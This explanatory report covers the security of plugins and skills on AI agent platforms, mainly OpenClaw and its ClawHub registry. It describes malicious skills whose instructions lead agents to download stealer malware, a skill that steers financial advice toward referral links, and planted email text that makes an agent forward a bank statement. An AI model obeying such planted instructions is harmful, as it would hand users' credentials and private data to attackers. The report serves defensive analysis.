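# Plugin trust in AI agent platforms: official packages, third-party packages and scanner warnings

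## What agent plugins are and how attackers began to use them

An AI agent platform is software that lets a language model use tools to act on a user's files, programs and accounts. Users extend these platforms with plugins, which are installable packages that add code, tools, written instructions or connections to outside services. Because a plugin may run code on a user's computer and act through the user's accounts, platform owners sort plugins by origin. An official package is one that the platform's owner publishes or vouches for as its own. A third-party package comes from anyone else, whether or not it has been reviewed. Many platforms also use scanners, which are programs that check packages for signs of malice or security weaknesses. The results determine whether the platform blocks an installation, warns about it or allows it without a warning.

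Two common kinds of plugin are the skill and the MCP server. A skill is a folder that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. It contains written instructions in a file named SKILL.md and often includes scripts. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent Claude Code in October 2025, and rival agents such as Codex CLI and Gemini CLI support the same format. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by where their code runs, with an MCP server's code running on a separately administered machine and a skill's code running on the user's own computer with the user's privileges. People find plugins in catalogues called registries, which many platforms call marketplaces.

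A user of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, can look for a skill to manage appointments by typing `openclaw skills search "calendar"`, the example in OpenClaw's documentation page *ClawHub*. The command searches ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each listing shows an owner, the published versions and files, download and star counts, and the state of any security scan. A second command installs the skill. In OpenClaw's walk-through, the agent picks up the skill when the user starts a new session.

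Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, describe what happens from there. At the start of a session the agent reads only the short header of SKILL.md, with the skill's name and description. When the user asks to move a dentist's appointment and the request matches that description, the agent loads the rest of the instructions and runs whatever code they call for. Nothing in this sequence obliges the user to read the instructions first. (OpenClaw reserves the word "plugin" for packaged extensions and lists skills separately, though both are plugins in the general sense.)

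### Code and instructions

An ordinary software package, such as a library from PyPI, the main registry for Python, acts through code that a computer runs. A skill can also act through text that a language model follows, and either the code or the text can do harm.

Guo and colleagues give an example of each. A skill named math-calculator hid a reverse shell in its calculation script, code that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and gives the attacker control of the command line. A malicious PyPI package, pyconau-funtimes, contained functionally identical code with a different address. The package's code ran during installation, whereas the skill's code ran when an agent executed the script.

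The other skill, google-workspace, needed no malicious code of its own because its author had written a "Prerequisites" section instructing the agent to download a program called openclaw-agent from an outside address and run it. Guo and colleagues compare this to a phishing email sent to an AI agent. VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus engines, found the same pattern in a skill called "Yahoo Finance". No engine flagged the file, which contained almost no code. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes the malware as the workflow that the skill sets out for the agent.

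Some packages split the harm between the two channels, which makes it harder to see. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, dissect a skill for editing PowerPoint files. One step of its instructions requires the agent to run a backup script on the finished presentation, and the script uploads the file to a third party's server. Read alone, the instruction looks like routine housekeeping. The script, read alone, looks like any of the many honest scripts that send a file somewhere. (The example comes from a public repository named promptinject-agent-skills, so it is probably a researchers' demonstration and not a captured attack.)

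Instructions can also do harm without any malware. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a skill called money-radar that offered advice on banks and brokerages. Its instructions told the agent to fetch a product list from an outside server before answering any financial question, and to always recommend products using the referral links in that list. The publisher earned a commission from the advice and could change the products at any time.

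### The growth of OpenClaw and ClawHub

OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's project, quickly gave attackers a large audience. *ClawdPwned*, an early audit of its skills, reported over 141,000 stars on GitHub, where developers use stars to bookmark projects. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reported more than 160,000. The project started as Clawdbot, became Moltbot after a trademark request, and took its present name days later. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* noted that each discarded name gave impostors another name to imitate.

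The registry grew even faster. Koi (2026), a security company, counted 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the beginning of February and more than 10,700 by 16 February. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) reconstructed a count of 33,399 listings for 20 March, and their own crawls found 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. The rush was over by then, and 63% of the listings visible in June dated from March and April. Monthly changes to OpenClaw's own code rose from 2,151 in December to 16,832 in May, then fell to 7,124 in June.

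At the time of the first attacks, a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). New users also had little feedback from others to guide them. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment.

### The first campaigns

In the earliest documented wave, from 27 to 29 January 2026, attackers published 28 malicious skills, most of them posing as cryptocurrency trading tools. A much larger wave followed between 31 January and 2 February. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists 386 skills from seven accounts, 354 of them from one publisher, hightower6eu. Many were copies of one another. For example, hightower6eu published 28 versions of an "auto-updater", each with a different random suffix on its name.

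Koi audited all 2,857 skills in the registry and disclosed its findings on 1 February. It judged 341 of them malicious, about 12%, and attributed 335 of those to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The attackers wrote a professional-looking page for each skill and listed a helper program as a fake prerequisite. Windows users got a link to a ZIP archive locked with a password, which keeps antivirus scanners from looking inside. Mac users got a line of text to paste into the Terminal, the Mac's command window. The line displayed a harmless-looking web address while it decoded a hidden command, which fetched a script from the attackers' server. The script downloaded a program, removed the marks that macOS attaches to downloaded files, and ran the program.

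The disguises followed what OpenClaw users were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social media tools, 34 bots for the prediction market Polymarket, 29 misspellings or variants of ClawHub's own name and 28 auto-updaters. Another 17 offered to connect the agent to Google's Gmail, Calendar, Sheets and Drive, so the person looking for a calendar skill could have met one of these. (With two smaller groups the categories add up to 345, more than the audit's total, so they must overlap or contain a slip.)

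Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals sell on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects keychain passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, documents, the SSH keys used to log in to remote servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program could log keystrokes. OpenSourceMalware thought a Mac file from the first wave was probably a strain of a different family, NovaStealer, while Bitdefender matched a file of the same name to Atomic Stealer. The Mac malware's family is therefore uncertain, but all three describe a program built to steal credentials and wallets.

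Six of the 341 skills fell outside the main campaign. Three used a fake "AuthTool" in much the same way. Two were Polymarket tools with what looked like working search code, but one line, around line 180, gave the attacker control of the machine whenever the user ran a search. The last posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, including its credentials, to an outside address.

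It is much less clear how many people lost anything. OpenSourceMalware attributed almost 7,000 downloads to hightower6eu's skills, but not every download necessarily led to an infection. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), researchers at the security company Snyk, also warn in *Technical Report* that publishers can inflate download counts. The investigators did establish what the malware can collect by taking it apart.

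The attacks continued after ClawHub added VirusTotal scans to its listings. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 more skills from two accounts. The text of these skills linked to a polished imitation of an OpenClaw download site instead of containing a hidden command. By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had reached 824 and now included fake security scanners. Unit 42 found new skills still using one of the original servers more than three months after the first reports.

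### Why the counts differ

Published figures for the share of skills that are malicious range from under 0.2% to about 17%. All the percentages in the table except Bitdefender's can be calculated from the counts beside them.

| Source | Registry and date | Skills examined | Malicious | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills, first week of February | not given | about 17% | malicious behaviour |
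| Koi | ClawHub, about 1 February | 2,857 | 341 (12%) | a person validated each finding |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub and another registry's top 100, early February | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) | manual review of part of the flagged skills |
| *ClawdPwned* | OpenClaw skills, early 2026 | 2,556 | 49 (1.9%) | "likely malicious" against a standard list of AI risks |
| Liu and colleagues | two other registries, January | 98,380 | 157 (0.2%) | behaviour in a test environment, then manual review |
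| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 (0.9%) | scanner, test runs, then manual review |

Much of the spread comes from how much proof each team required. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' scanner found critical problems in 534 skills, or 13.4%, close to Koi's share. Their figure of 76 includes only cases that a person confirmed, and they present it as an undercount because they didn't have time to review everything the scanner flagged. Liu and colleagues required more proof. They ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers baited with fake credentials, then manually reviewed the 762 that did something notable. They also searched registries that index code already on GitHub, so their low share is weak evidence about ClawHub.

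The counts also depend on when they were made, since attackers were adding skills by the hundred. Tom's Hardware, citing an early version of OpenSourceMalware's report, gave 14 malicious skills for three days in January, while the updated report gives 28 for the same days. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the security response team Antiy CERT had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February. That is well above the 824 that Koi reported eleven days later. The two teams probably counted different things, perhaps uploads in one case and distinct listings in the other.

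Zhao and colleagues' April count of 627 skills includes 354 from hightower6eu, exactly the number OpenSourceMalware reported in February. The match doesn't show that those skills were still available in April, because OpenSourceMalware had already listed the publisher as deleted from ClawHub. OpenSourceMalware had also complained that ClawHub's public copy on GitHub kept skills after the registry dropped them. If the April collection drew on such a copy, 627 overstates how many of the skills a ClawHub user could still install that month. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 remained identifiable in the registry.

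Koi's audit is the best guide to the first days of February because it covered every listing and a person checked each finding. Koi flagged 341 skills but does not explain how it cleared the other 2,516, so 341 is closer to a minimum than a full count. The figure also counts listings rather than independent attackers, and nearly all of those listings belonged to one campaign.

### Four questions at installation

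Before installing a package, a platform has to settle four things: who published it, what it contains, what it may do, and who decides. Xiong and Zhang similarly propose that registries have separate layers for provenance, package review, limits on the host machine and run-time monitoring, and they argue against merging these into one trust score. The counterfeit Google Workspace skills show that the answer to one of these questions does not determine the others.

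ClawHub showed which account had published such a skill, and in June 99.8% of its listings included an owner. But an account name doesn't establish who is behind the account, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that nobody could have distinguished the twelve malicious accounts from honest new publishers in advance. Provenance is a stronger standard that requires recorded evidence of who published a package, from which source and in which exact version.

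Anyone who opened the skill's folder might have found only a page of plausible documentation and a link, because the malware was stored elsewhere. Automated scans of such packages give uneven results. The three scanners that cover ClawHub disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings that Xiong and Zhang compared.

A calendar skill needs access to a calendar and little else, so its permissions should be narrow. But OpenClaw runs shell commands, file operations and network requests on the user's machine, and VirusTotal's analysts warned that a bad skill puts practically the whole system at risk unless the user isolates the agent.

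In February, users mostly had to decide for themselves whether to install a skill. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that they could not review the volume of submissions in time, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), and their security documentation equated installing a skill with letting it run code locally. A registry can also refuse a listing, and an employer can set an install policy that allows, warns about or blocks installations. Bitdefender had already detected OpenClaw in corporate environments hundreds of times. When an agent reads a skill's "Prerequisites" section and follows it unprompted, the second installation, which delivers the malware, may happen without anyone deciding on it.

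## What an installed plugin can run and whose accounts it can use

The fake Google Workspace skills harmed people by getting a program onto their computers. A plugin can also do harm without running anything on the owner's machine, for instance by using a mailbox token to forward the owner's private mail. It helps to assess these dangers separately. Execution risk concerns what code runs, in which process, and which files and network connections it can reach. Identity scope is the set of accounts, credentials and permissions a plugin or agent can use.

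A calendar plugin that runs entirely on its vendor's server can't touch the user's disk, but if it has permission to edit the calendar, it could delete every appointment. A plugin that only converts dates between formats needs no account, but if it runs as ordinary code on the user's machine, it may be able to open the file that holds the calendar token and use the token to access the calendar. A plugin may therefore be able to use more accounts than those listed as connected to it.

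### Where the code runs

OpenClaw's main process is the Gateway, a long-running program that connects language models, messaging accounts and tools. Native plugins, those written specifically for OpenClaw, run inside it. At startup, the Gateway looks for candidate plugins and reads their manifests, the files that describe each package. It rejects unsafe candidates, applies the owner's configuration, decides which plugins to enable and then loads their code. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, OpenClaw may also load a trusted native plugin's entry code without activating the plugin, to find out what it offers. An inactive plugin may therefore already have run some code.

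Packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, can include scripts that run during installation. According to OpenClaw's *Install plugins*, the platform disables these scripts when it installs a plugin's dependencies. This blocks the method used by the malicious PyPI package pyconau-funtimes, which ran code during installation. It does little to stop a malicious native plugin, because the plugin's main code still runs once the Gateway loads it.

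From then on, nothing separates the plugin from the rest of the Gateway. Security advisory GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf concerns a function that lets a plugin run commands on the host machine. GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026) dates the advisory to 3 March and gives it a medium severity score of 5.3 out of 10. OpenClaw's developers treat plugins as trusted code, and according to the copy of the advisory at Vulners, another vulnerability database, plugins already have the same operating-system privileges as OpenClaw itself. Without that function, a plugin could still run commands through the standard library of Node, the program that runs OpenClaw's JavaScript.

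The advisory covers all versions before 2026.2.19 and recommends an upgrade. Upgrading does not confine native plugins, because OpenClaw still loads them into the Gateway's process. The developers described the advisory as a clarification of the trust boundary. The severity score also understates what a malicious plugin could do. It includes no loss of confidential data, but a malicious native plugin could read any file that OpenClaw can read.

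Other designs put the code elsewhere.

| Design | Where the plugin's code runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Native OpenClaw plugin | inside the Gateway | the Gateway's memory, files and network connections |
| Separate local process | in its own process, usually under the same user account | the user's files and the network, but not ordinarily the Gateway's memory |
| Sandboxed plugin | in a restricted runtime or container | whatever the host program passes in |
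| Remote MCP server | on a machine that someone else may run | data the agent sends, and accounts for which the server holds tokens |

MCP servers appear in two rows of this table because the protocol also allows local servers, which the agent platform starts as separate programs on the user's machine. Running a plugin as a separate process keeps its crashes and bugs from bringing down the agent, but protects much less against theft, since programs running under the same user account can usually open the same credential files.

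OpenClaw can also install bundles made for other agents, such as Claude, Codex and Cursor. It imports no runtime code from these bundles into the Gateway, but they may contain skills and MCP servers, whose scripts can run when an agent follows a skill's instructions or the platform starts a server.

A sandbox restricts code more firmly. TLSNotary (2026), whose software lets people prove to others what a website showed them, runs each plugin in a WebAssembly sandbox without network or file access. The plugin can use only the functions that the host program provides. Three of those functions handle private data, however, because the product must work with traffic from sites where the user is logged in. The risk from running the plugin's code is low, but its access to the user's accounts can still be considerable.

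Sandboxes also fail when configured loosely. Huang (2026) warned in *OpenClaw Threat Model* that a container with access to Docker's control socket, which carries commands to the container software, can take control of the host's containers. OpenClaw can use Docker to isolate an agent's tools, but native plugins run in the Gateway, so this doesn't contain them unless the owner puts the whole Gateway in a container.

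Users of a remote MCP server cannot inspect the plugin's code, and the server's operator sees whatever the agent sends. If a remote server manages someone's email, nearly all the risk comes from its access to the account.

### Tokens, scopes and shared credentials

Programs usually get limited access to an account through the OAuth standard. The user logs in at the service itself, say Google Calendar, and approves the program's request. The service then gives the program a token, so the program never receives the password. Each token has scopes, which are the kinds of action it permits, and usually an expiry date. Google has separate scopes for reading and editing calendars, so a plugin that only lists appointments doesn't need permission to change them.

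Auth0 compared OpenClaw skills unfavourably with this arrangement, saying that the skills had no permission declaration at installation and no scoped tokens. Auth0 sells identity services, so it has a commercial interest in the remedy, but its technical point is sound. A program with a password or an unrestricted API key can do anything that the password or key allows.

Scopes restrict the types of action a token allows, but they don't account for the reason for an action. A token that lets an agent move a dentist appointment also lets it move every other appointment. The calendar service can check that the token is valid and that its scope covers editing, but not whether the owner wanted a particular edit.

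The risk to a user's accounts depends on how credentials are stored as well as on their scope. In February 2026 Huang found that OpenClaw kept OAuth tokens, API keys and pairing credentials in unencrypted JSON files. Huang recommended using the operating system's keychain instead, and noted that OpenClaw's security audit flags credential folders that other users of the machine can read. That check helps protect credentials from other users but not from a native plugin, which runs as the same user as the Gateway.

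If an email plugin and a travel plugin share one Google token, Google can't tell which plugin sent a message, and the owner can't revoke the travel plugin's access without also revoking the email plugin's. Separate tokens solve both problems, as long as each plugin can reach only its own.

In an upgrade note for shared Gateways, OpenClaw warned that agents with session tools can, by default, read and search other agents' conversations, including those of other users. Administrators can narrow this access, but OpenClaw recommends separate Gateways for users who don't trust one another.

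Attackers with stolen tokens can take a company's data without running any code on its computers. In an August 2025 attack, hackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product that companies connect to their Salesforce customer databases. Google's threat researchers reported that the hackers used the tokens to export data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys. The companies had approved Drift's access, and Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine.

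### The confused deputy

In the Drift case the attackers held the tokens, but often an attacker doesn't need them, because a program that already has the authority will act on the attacker's behalf. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Hardy's example was a compiler with permission to write to a protected system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing file. A user without access to that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

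OpenClaw's installer had a flaw of this type. OSV's *CVE-2026-62194* (2026) describes plugin-install commands that let callers with little trust take actions or make lasting changes beyond their authorization. The flaw affected versions from 2026.5.20 until the release of 2026.6.9 and has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62193* (2026) covers a related flaw in versions from 2026.6.5, with a score of 6.9. The code around the install command could skip the install policy check, so a caller without the authority to add plugins could use the installer's authority to get one installed. Neither record shows that anyone exploited the flaws. INCIBE notes that the effect depends on how the operator has configured OpenClaw and whether untrusted input can reach the command.

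The November 2025 revision of the MCP authorization specification guards against a more elaborate attack, which exploits a user's earlier approval. In one example, an MCP server connects many agents to one file-storage company under a single client ID. When a user first approves the connection, the storage company's login page saves a cookie in the user's browser to record the approval. An attacker then registers a new client with the MCP server and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the storage company matches the cookie to the client ID and skips the consent screen. The MCP server then sends an authorization code to the attacker's address, and the attacker can use the code to obtain a token and reach the user's files through the server.

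To prevent this, an MCP server of this kind must obtain the user's consent separately for each client. The specification also requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other server. To call another service, the server must use a separate token rather than pass on the one it received. These rules apply only to servers that use the protocol's authorization system, which is optional. Local servers generally take their credentials from the environment in which they start.

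None of this protects an agent that misreads its instructions. Suppose a stranger emails the owner an invitation containing hidden text that tells the agent to forward the latest bank statement. The agent has a valid token for the right mail server, and the token's scope covers sending mail, so every OAuth check succeeds. Huang rated this kind of attack, in which planted text leads an agent to misuse its tools, as critical for OpenClaw. Preventing it requires either limiting what the agent can do after it has read untrusted text or having a person check the action.

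### How one plugin can add ten leak paths

Each new plugin enlarges the tool surface, the set of actions an agent can take through its installed tools. The danger can grow faster than the number of tools because an agent can combine them.

An agent might have five tools that read private data (email, calendar, documents, chat history and a customer database) and four others that can send data out (through email, chat messages, web requests and calendar invitations). Data from any of the five could leave through any of the four, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 possible paths for a leak. If the owner installs a plugin for a notes service, with one tool that reads notes and one that publishes them as a web page, the number of paths rises to 6 × 5 = 30.

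Nine of the ten new paths involve a tool that the owner already had. Notes can leave through the four older sending tools, and data from the five older reading tools can be published on a web page. Only the path from notes to web page lies entirely within the plugin. A reviewer who looks at the plugin by itself will find only that path, which is a reason to test scanners on combined skills as well as single ones.

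In general, an agent with *r* reading tools and *s* sending tools has *r* × *s* such paths, and a plugin that adds one of each creates *r* + *s* + 1 more. The same notes plugin would add 31 paths to an agent with twenty reading tools and ten sending tools. An owner who requires approval for one of the five sending tools in the example puts a human check on six paths.

The count gives equal weight to every path, although one from the customer database to a public page matters more than one from the calendar to a private team chat. Narrow scopes or a list of permitted recipients may close some paths. Data leaks through a path only if something causes the agent to use it, so an agent that opens strangers' emails is at greater risk than one that reads only its owner's documents.

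The figure of 30 is too low in other respects. A tool that runs shell commands can read a file and upload it without any other tool. A tool that fetches web pages can send data out by including it in the address it requests. Agents can also move data in several steps, for example by copying a document into a folder that another program later shares. The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* points out that a paired phone or computer can extend the agent's reach to cameras, notifications and system commands.

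The count does not include OpenClaw's hooks. A hook is plugin code that runs at a set point in the agent's work, and one type can change a tool call's parameters before the tool runs. A plugin that contains only hooks adds no reading or sending tools, so the total stays at 30, but the plugin could still change the recipient of an email.

### Capability consent in OpenClaw

OpenClaw has a procedure called capability consent, in which the user approves the kinds of access a plugin declares. For example, when a model needs an additional plugin to run, OpenClaw's set-up screens can show where the plugin comes from and which capabilities it requests. If the user approves, OpenClaw installs the plugin and tests the model. If the user declines, the Mac app reports that set-up was cancelled and offers to try again, according to OpenClaw's release notes.

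The word "capability" also has a technical meaning that has little to do with permission. *Plugin internals* uses it for a type of function that a native plugin registers with the Gateway, such as text generation, speech, web search or a messaging channel. The OpenAI plugin registers several. Users can learn from these labels what a plugin is for, but much less about which files or accounts its code could reach. A plugin can register tools, commands, background services and web routes without having any capability in this sense. OpenClaw calls such a plugin "non-capability", which could easily mislead users about what it can do.

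If a plugin needs consent, the user must accept its capabilities before the installation takes effect. OpenClaw can reuse an earlier acceptance if it is still valid. Otherwise it requires a new one, even if the user runs the install command with `--force`, which confirms where a package comes from and allows it to replace an existing copy but doesn't approve capabilities. The user can approve them with `--accept-capabilities`, which OpenClaw's *Plugins CLI* lists for installing, enabling and reloading plugins.

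Updates can also require a new review, presumably when the new version requests access that the user hasn't accepted. Since version 2026.8.2, OpenClaw has responded by keeping the old plugin, blocking the requested Gateway restart and reporting what the user needs to do. The user then reviews the request and completes the update with a repair command. This is a sensible default because an unattended update can't give a plugin more access than the user agreed to. However, an important security fix may have to wait until someone reads the request.

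The `--accept-capabilities` option is a weak point. OpenClaw instructs users to add it only after a review, but an administrator can put it in a script that installs plugins on a hundred machines. OpenClaw can record the acceptance but can't check whether anyone read the request.

Plugins that ship with OpenClaw, and verified first-party plugins from its catalogue, do not need capability consent. The exemption covers set-up, installation, enabling, updates and repairs. It depends on where the copy came from, so a local copy with an official plugin's name still needs consent.

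Official native plugins are probably exempt from the prompt because the user has already trusted the same developers with the Gateway. With a prompt, the user would have to trust them a second time for code that has the same privileges. The user would also see many prompts, since a little over half of the bundled plugins are on by default. Most of these connect to model and speech providers, and a new user would have little basis for refusing any of them.

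That reasoning covers the developers' honesty but not their mistakes. An official plugin still enlarges the tool surface, and it can have weaknesses that the Gateway doesn't have. For example, according to the release notes for 2026.8.2, the official memory plugin `@openclaw/memory-lancedb` could still install an old, vulnerable version of Sharp, an image-processing library, through an optional dependency. The developers' review found that the plugin's main functions don't load the affected component, so the practical danger was probably small. A capability prompt wouldn't have revealed the problem.

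The exemption doesn't grant OAuth, operating-system or runtime tool permissions. Someone who installs the official Discord plugin can skip capability consent but must still supply credentials for a Discord account. Discord decides what those credentials permit, and OpenClaw's developers can't approve access to the account on the owner's behalf.

Tool permissions apply later, while the agent is working, and OpenClaw controls them in several separate ways. An optional tool stays hidden from the model until the user adds it to a list of allowed tools. A plugin can pause before a particular action and ask for permission. Commands on the host machine have their own approval system. One decision doesn't replace another, so a user who has accepted a plugin's capabilities may still have to approve a command later.

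The exemption doesn't give a plugin operating-system permissions that OpenClaw lacks, such as administrator rights. But a native plugin has the Gateway's privileges from the moment it loads. If the owner has already allowed OpenClaw to read the Documents folder, the plugin can read it too, without a new request from the operating system.

### Whether OpenClaw enforces what a plugin declares

Without consent, OpenClaw won't finish installing a plugin that needs approval, and it keeps the old version when an update needs approval. Consent doesn't override the owner's other rules. If a list of permitted plugins excludes a package, `--accept-capabilities` won't add it.

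Once a native plugin is running, its declaration doesn't limit what its code can do. A plugin that declared only a speech function could read the user's SSH keys and send them to a server, because its code has the Gateway's privileges. The controls on tools offer little protection, because they apply when the model calls a tool or when the plugin's author has chosen to request permission, and a malicious author would leave the request out. The owner can run `openclaw plugins inspect` to see what a plugin has registered at run time, but by then its code has already loaded, and the code can read files without registering anything.

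For native plugins, then, capability consent is a form of disclosure. It is useful when the plugin's author is honest, since an owner may reasonably decide that a calendar plugin should not offer a web service. If the author is dishonest, it protects the owner about as little as the description on the plugin's listing does.

Some other programs enforce declarations by making plugins go through the host. According to Zed's *Extension Capabilities*, users of the code editor can restrict what extensions may do, for example by limiting downloads to files from GitHub, and a call that exceeds the grant returns an error. However, the grant can be very broad. Zed's example configuration includes an entry that allows extensions to run any command with any arguments.

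Samuel, a small plugin manager, records the permissions the user grants in a file and checks them whenever a plugin tries to write a file, use the network or run a program. If a plugin in its WebAssembly sandbox tries to write to a location it didn't declare, Samuel blocks the write. Plugins in containers have no network connection unless the user granted one. An undeclared upload would therefore fail even if nobody had noticed it in the code.

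StreamNook, an app for the streaming site Twitch, applies a similar idea to login credentials. Granting a plugin the credential capability at installation doesn't give it a login token. The app prompts the user again when the plugin first requests the token, and it logs every handover. The prompt states that the token lets the plugin do anything the Twitch login allows, and StreamNook doesn't control what the plugin does after receiving it.

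To match Zed or Samuel, OpenClaw would have to move native plugins out of the Gateway's process, or run them in a restricted environment, and then check their requests from outside. Adding more detail to its consent screen wouldn't be enough. Restricting plugins this way would probably break many existing ones, which rely on close access to the Gateway to provide models, memory and messaging channels.

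For now, the strongest limits on a native plugin are those the owner sets outside OpenClaw. The owner can run the Gateway under a separate user account or in a container, without access to personal files. The owner can also give the agent its own email address and a read-only calendar token. A malicious plugin could still steal that token, but couldn't use it to delete an appointment.

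## How a platform establishes that a package is official

OpenClaw exempts a plugin from capability consent depending on where that copy came from, and it gives official plugins other privileges too. According to its notes, version 2026.5.4 gave official diagnostics plugins access to an internal stream of events that stayed closed to other installed plugins, and let the official Codex plugin keep the reserved command `/codex` (OpenClaw, 2026). Some messaging channels don't start unless OpenClaw recognises their plugin as trusted. A third-party package mistaken for an official one could therefore gain privileges as well as the user's confidence.

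OpenClaw needs a way to check whether a copy of a plugin, such as the Discord plugin, is the one its developers released. Six kinds of evidence are relevant.

| Evidence | What it shows | How an outsider can imitate or defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, such as `discord` | what the author called the package | choose the same name |
| Namespace, such as `@openclaw/` | that the registry let the publisher use this prefix | find a registry that doesn't check who owns the prefix |
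| Catalogue entry | that the platform's owner lists the package | get the platform to match a different package to the entry |
| Download source | which server or folder supplied the files | publish on the same open registry, or redirect the download |
| Publisher signature | that someone with the publisher's key approved this exact file | steal the key, or take over the system that signs releases |
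| Matching file hash | that two files are identical | supply both the file and the hash |

### Names and namespaces

Anyone can choose a plugin's name. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, different publishers on ClawHub may give their plugins the same id, but one OpenClaw installation can use only one plugin for each id. An installation could not use two packages with the id `discord`, for example.

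Short names can also mislead users when there is no attacker. Before version 2026.5.3, a user who typed `openclaw plugins install brave` could receive an unrelated npm package instead of OpenClaw's plugin for Brave's web search. That version fixed the problem by looking up such names in OpenClaw's official catalogue (OpenClaw, 2026).

A namespace, or scope, is the prefix in a package name, such as `@openclaw` in `@openclaw/discord`. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) explains that only authorised members of an organisation can publish under its scope on npm. ClawHub has a similar rule. If the account @vintageayu tries to publish a package called `@openclaw/dronzer`, ClawHub rejects the upload and suggests `@vintageayu/dronzer`. ClawHub also bans sixteen topic labels on skills, including "official", "verified" and "trusted", regardless of capitalisation.

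A scope is only as reliable as the registry's enforcement, and in June 2026 Manifold Security, a security company, found that ClawHub's had gaps.

### The 23 plugins under official names

Manifold counted 1,508 plugins on ClawHub, of which 557 had a scope. It found that 23 plugins under `@openclaw` or `@clawhub`, including `@openclaw/security-gate`, `@openclaw/fiat-wallet` and `@clawhub/aisa-twitter-api`, belonged to accounts unconnected with either project. All 23 ran code in the agent's environment. Several could make payments autonomously, run git commands on the host machine or export the agent's configuration, according to VPNCentral's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*.

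ClawHub had already documented its ownership rule. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* reports that the registry had not applied its reservation of official scopes to every package already published. Most likely, ClawHub checked new uploads but not older packages, though Underhill says only that enforcement was inconsistent.

Manifold's researchers reviewed all 23 plugins by hand and found no outright malicious code. Some of the publishers may not have meant to deceive anyone. Two of the account names VPNCentral lists, 100yenadmin and justiceessielp, also appear among the contributors thanked in OpenClaw's May release notes. If these are the same people, they were helping to develop OpenClaw and may have used the scope to show which program their plugins worked with.

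The `@openclaw` scope was misleading even if the publisher meant well. A user who installed `@openclaw/security-gate` had reason to think that OpenClaw's developers had written it and would be responsible for its updates. ClawHub's scanner could not correct that impression, because a scanner that looks for harmful code doesn't flag harmless code for having a misleading name. It marked six of the plugins as suspicious and 17, including `security-gate`, as clean.

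Manifold reported the problem on 17 June through GitHub's private channel for security reports and sent an email the next day. By 19 June ClawHub had unlisted the plugins, which hid them from public view. This protected people who had not yet found them, but unlisting does not remove copies that people have already installed.

ClawHub also added a process for disputes over names. According to OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, an organisation can ask staff to review a name by filing a public issue with evidence, such as control of a web domain, a GitHub project's history or ownership of the same scope on npm. Staff may then reserve the name, transfer it, hide the listing, ask for more proof or decline the request.

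The registry needs this process even if it enforces the scope rule perfectly. The rule establishes only that the publisher controls a ClawHub account, which may not belong to the organisation it is named after. If a bank has never joined ClawHub, somebody else could register its name as a handle and publish under the matching scope without breaking the rule. Staff can correct this, but only after the bank notices it.

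### Signatures, hashes and catalogues

A publisher uses a private key to compute a digital signature for a file. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key and that the file hasn't changed since. The user must still know whose public key it is, because an impostor can sign a malicious plugin with their own key.

ClawHub's trusted publishing feature has a similar purpose. The publisher uploads a package once in the ordinary way, then names a GitHub repository and a workflow file, which contains the instructions for building and uploading new releases. When the workflow later publishes a release, GitHub supplies a statement identifying the repository and workflow, which ClawHub checks against the publisher's settings. The publisher no longer has to keep a long-lived ClawHub token in the repository, where it could be stolen.

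This is good evidence of where a release came from, but it doesn't show that the code is safe. An attacker who can change the repository can publish through the approved workflow. Releases that start automatically when a developer adds a version tag also still need a long-lived token, so a stolen token may still be enough to publish a false release.

A file hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single character changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. When OpenClaw downloads a plugin from ClawHub, it compares the file's hash with the one the registry recorded. Some older packages have hashes only for the individual files inside them, so OpenClaw unpacks these packages and rejects any that have missing, altered or extra files.

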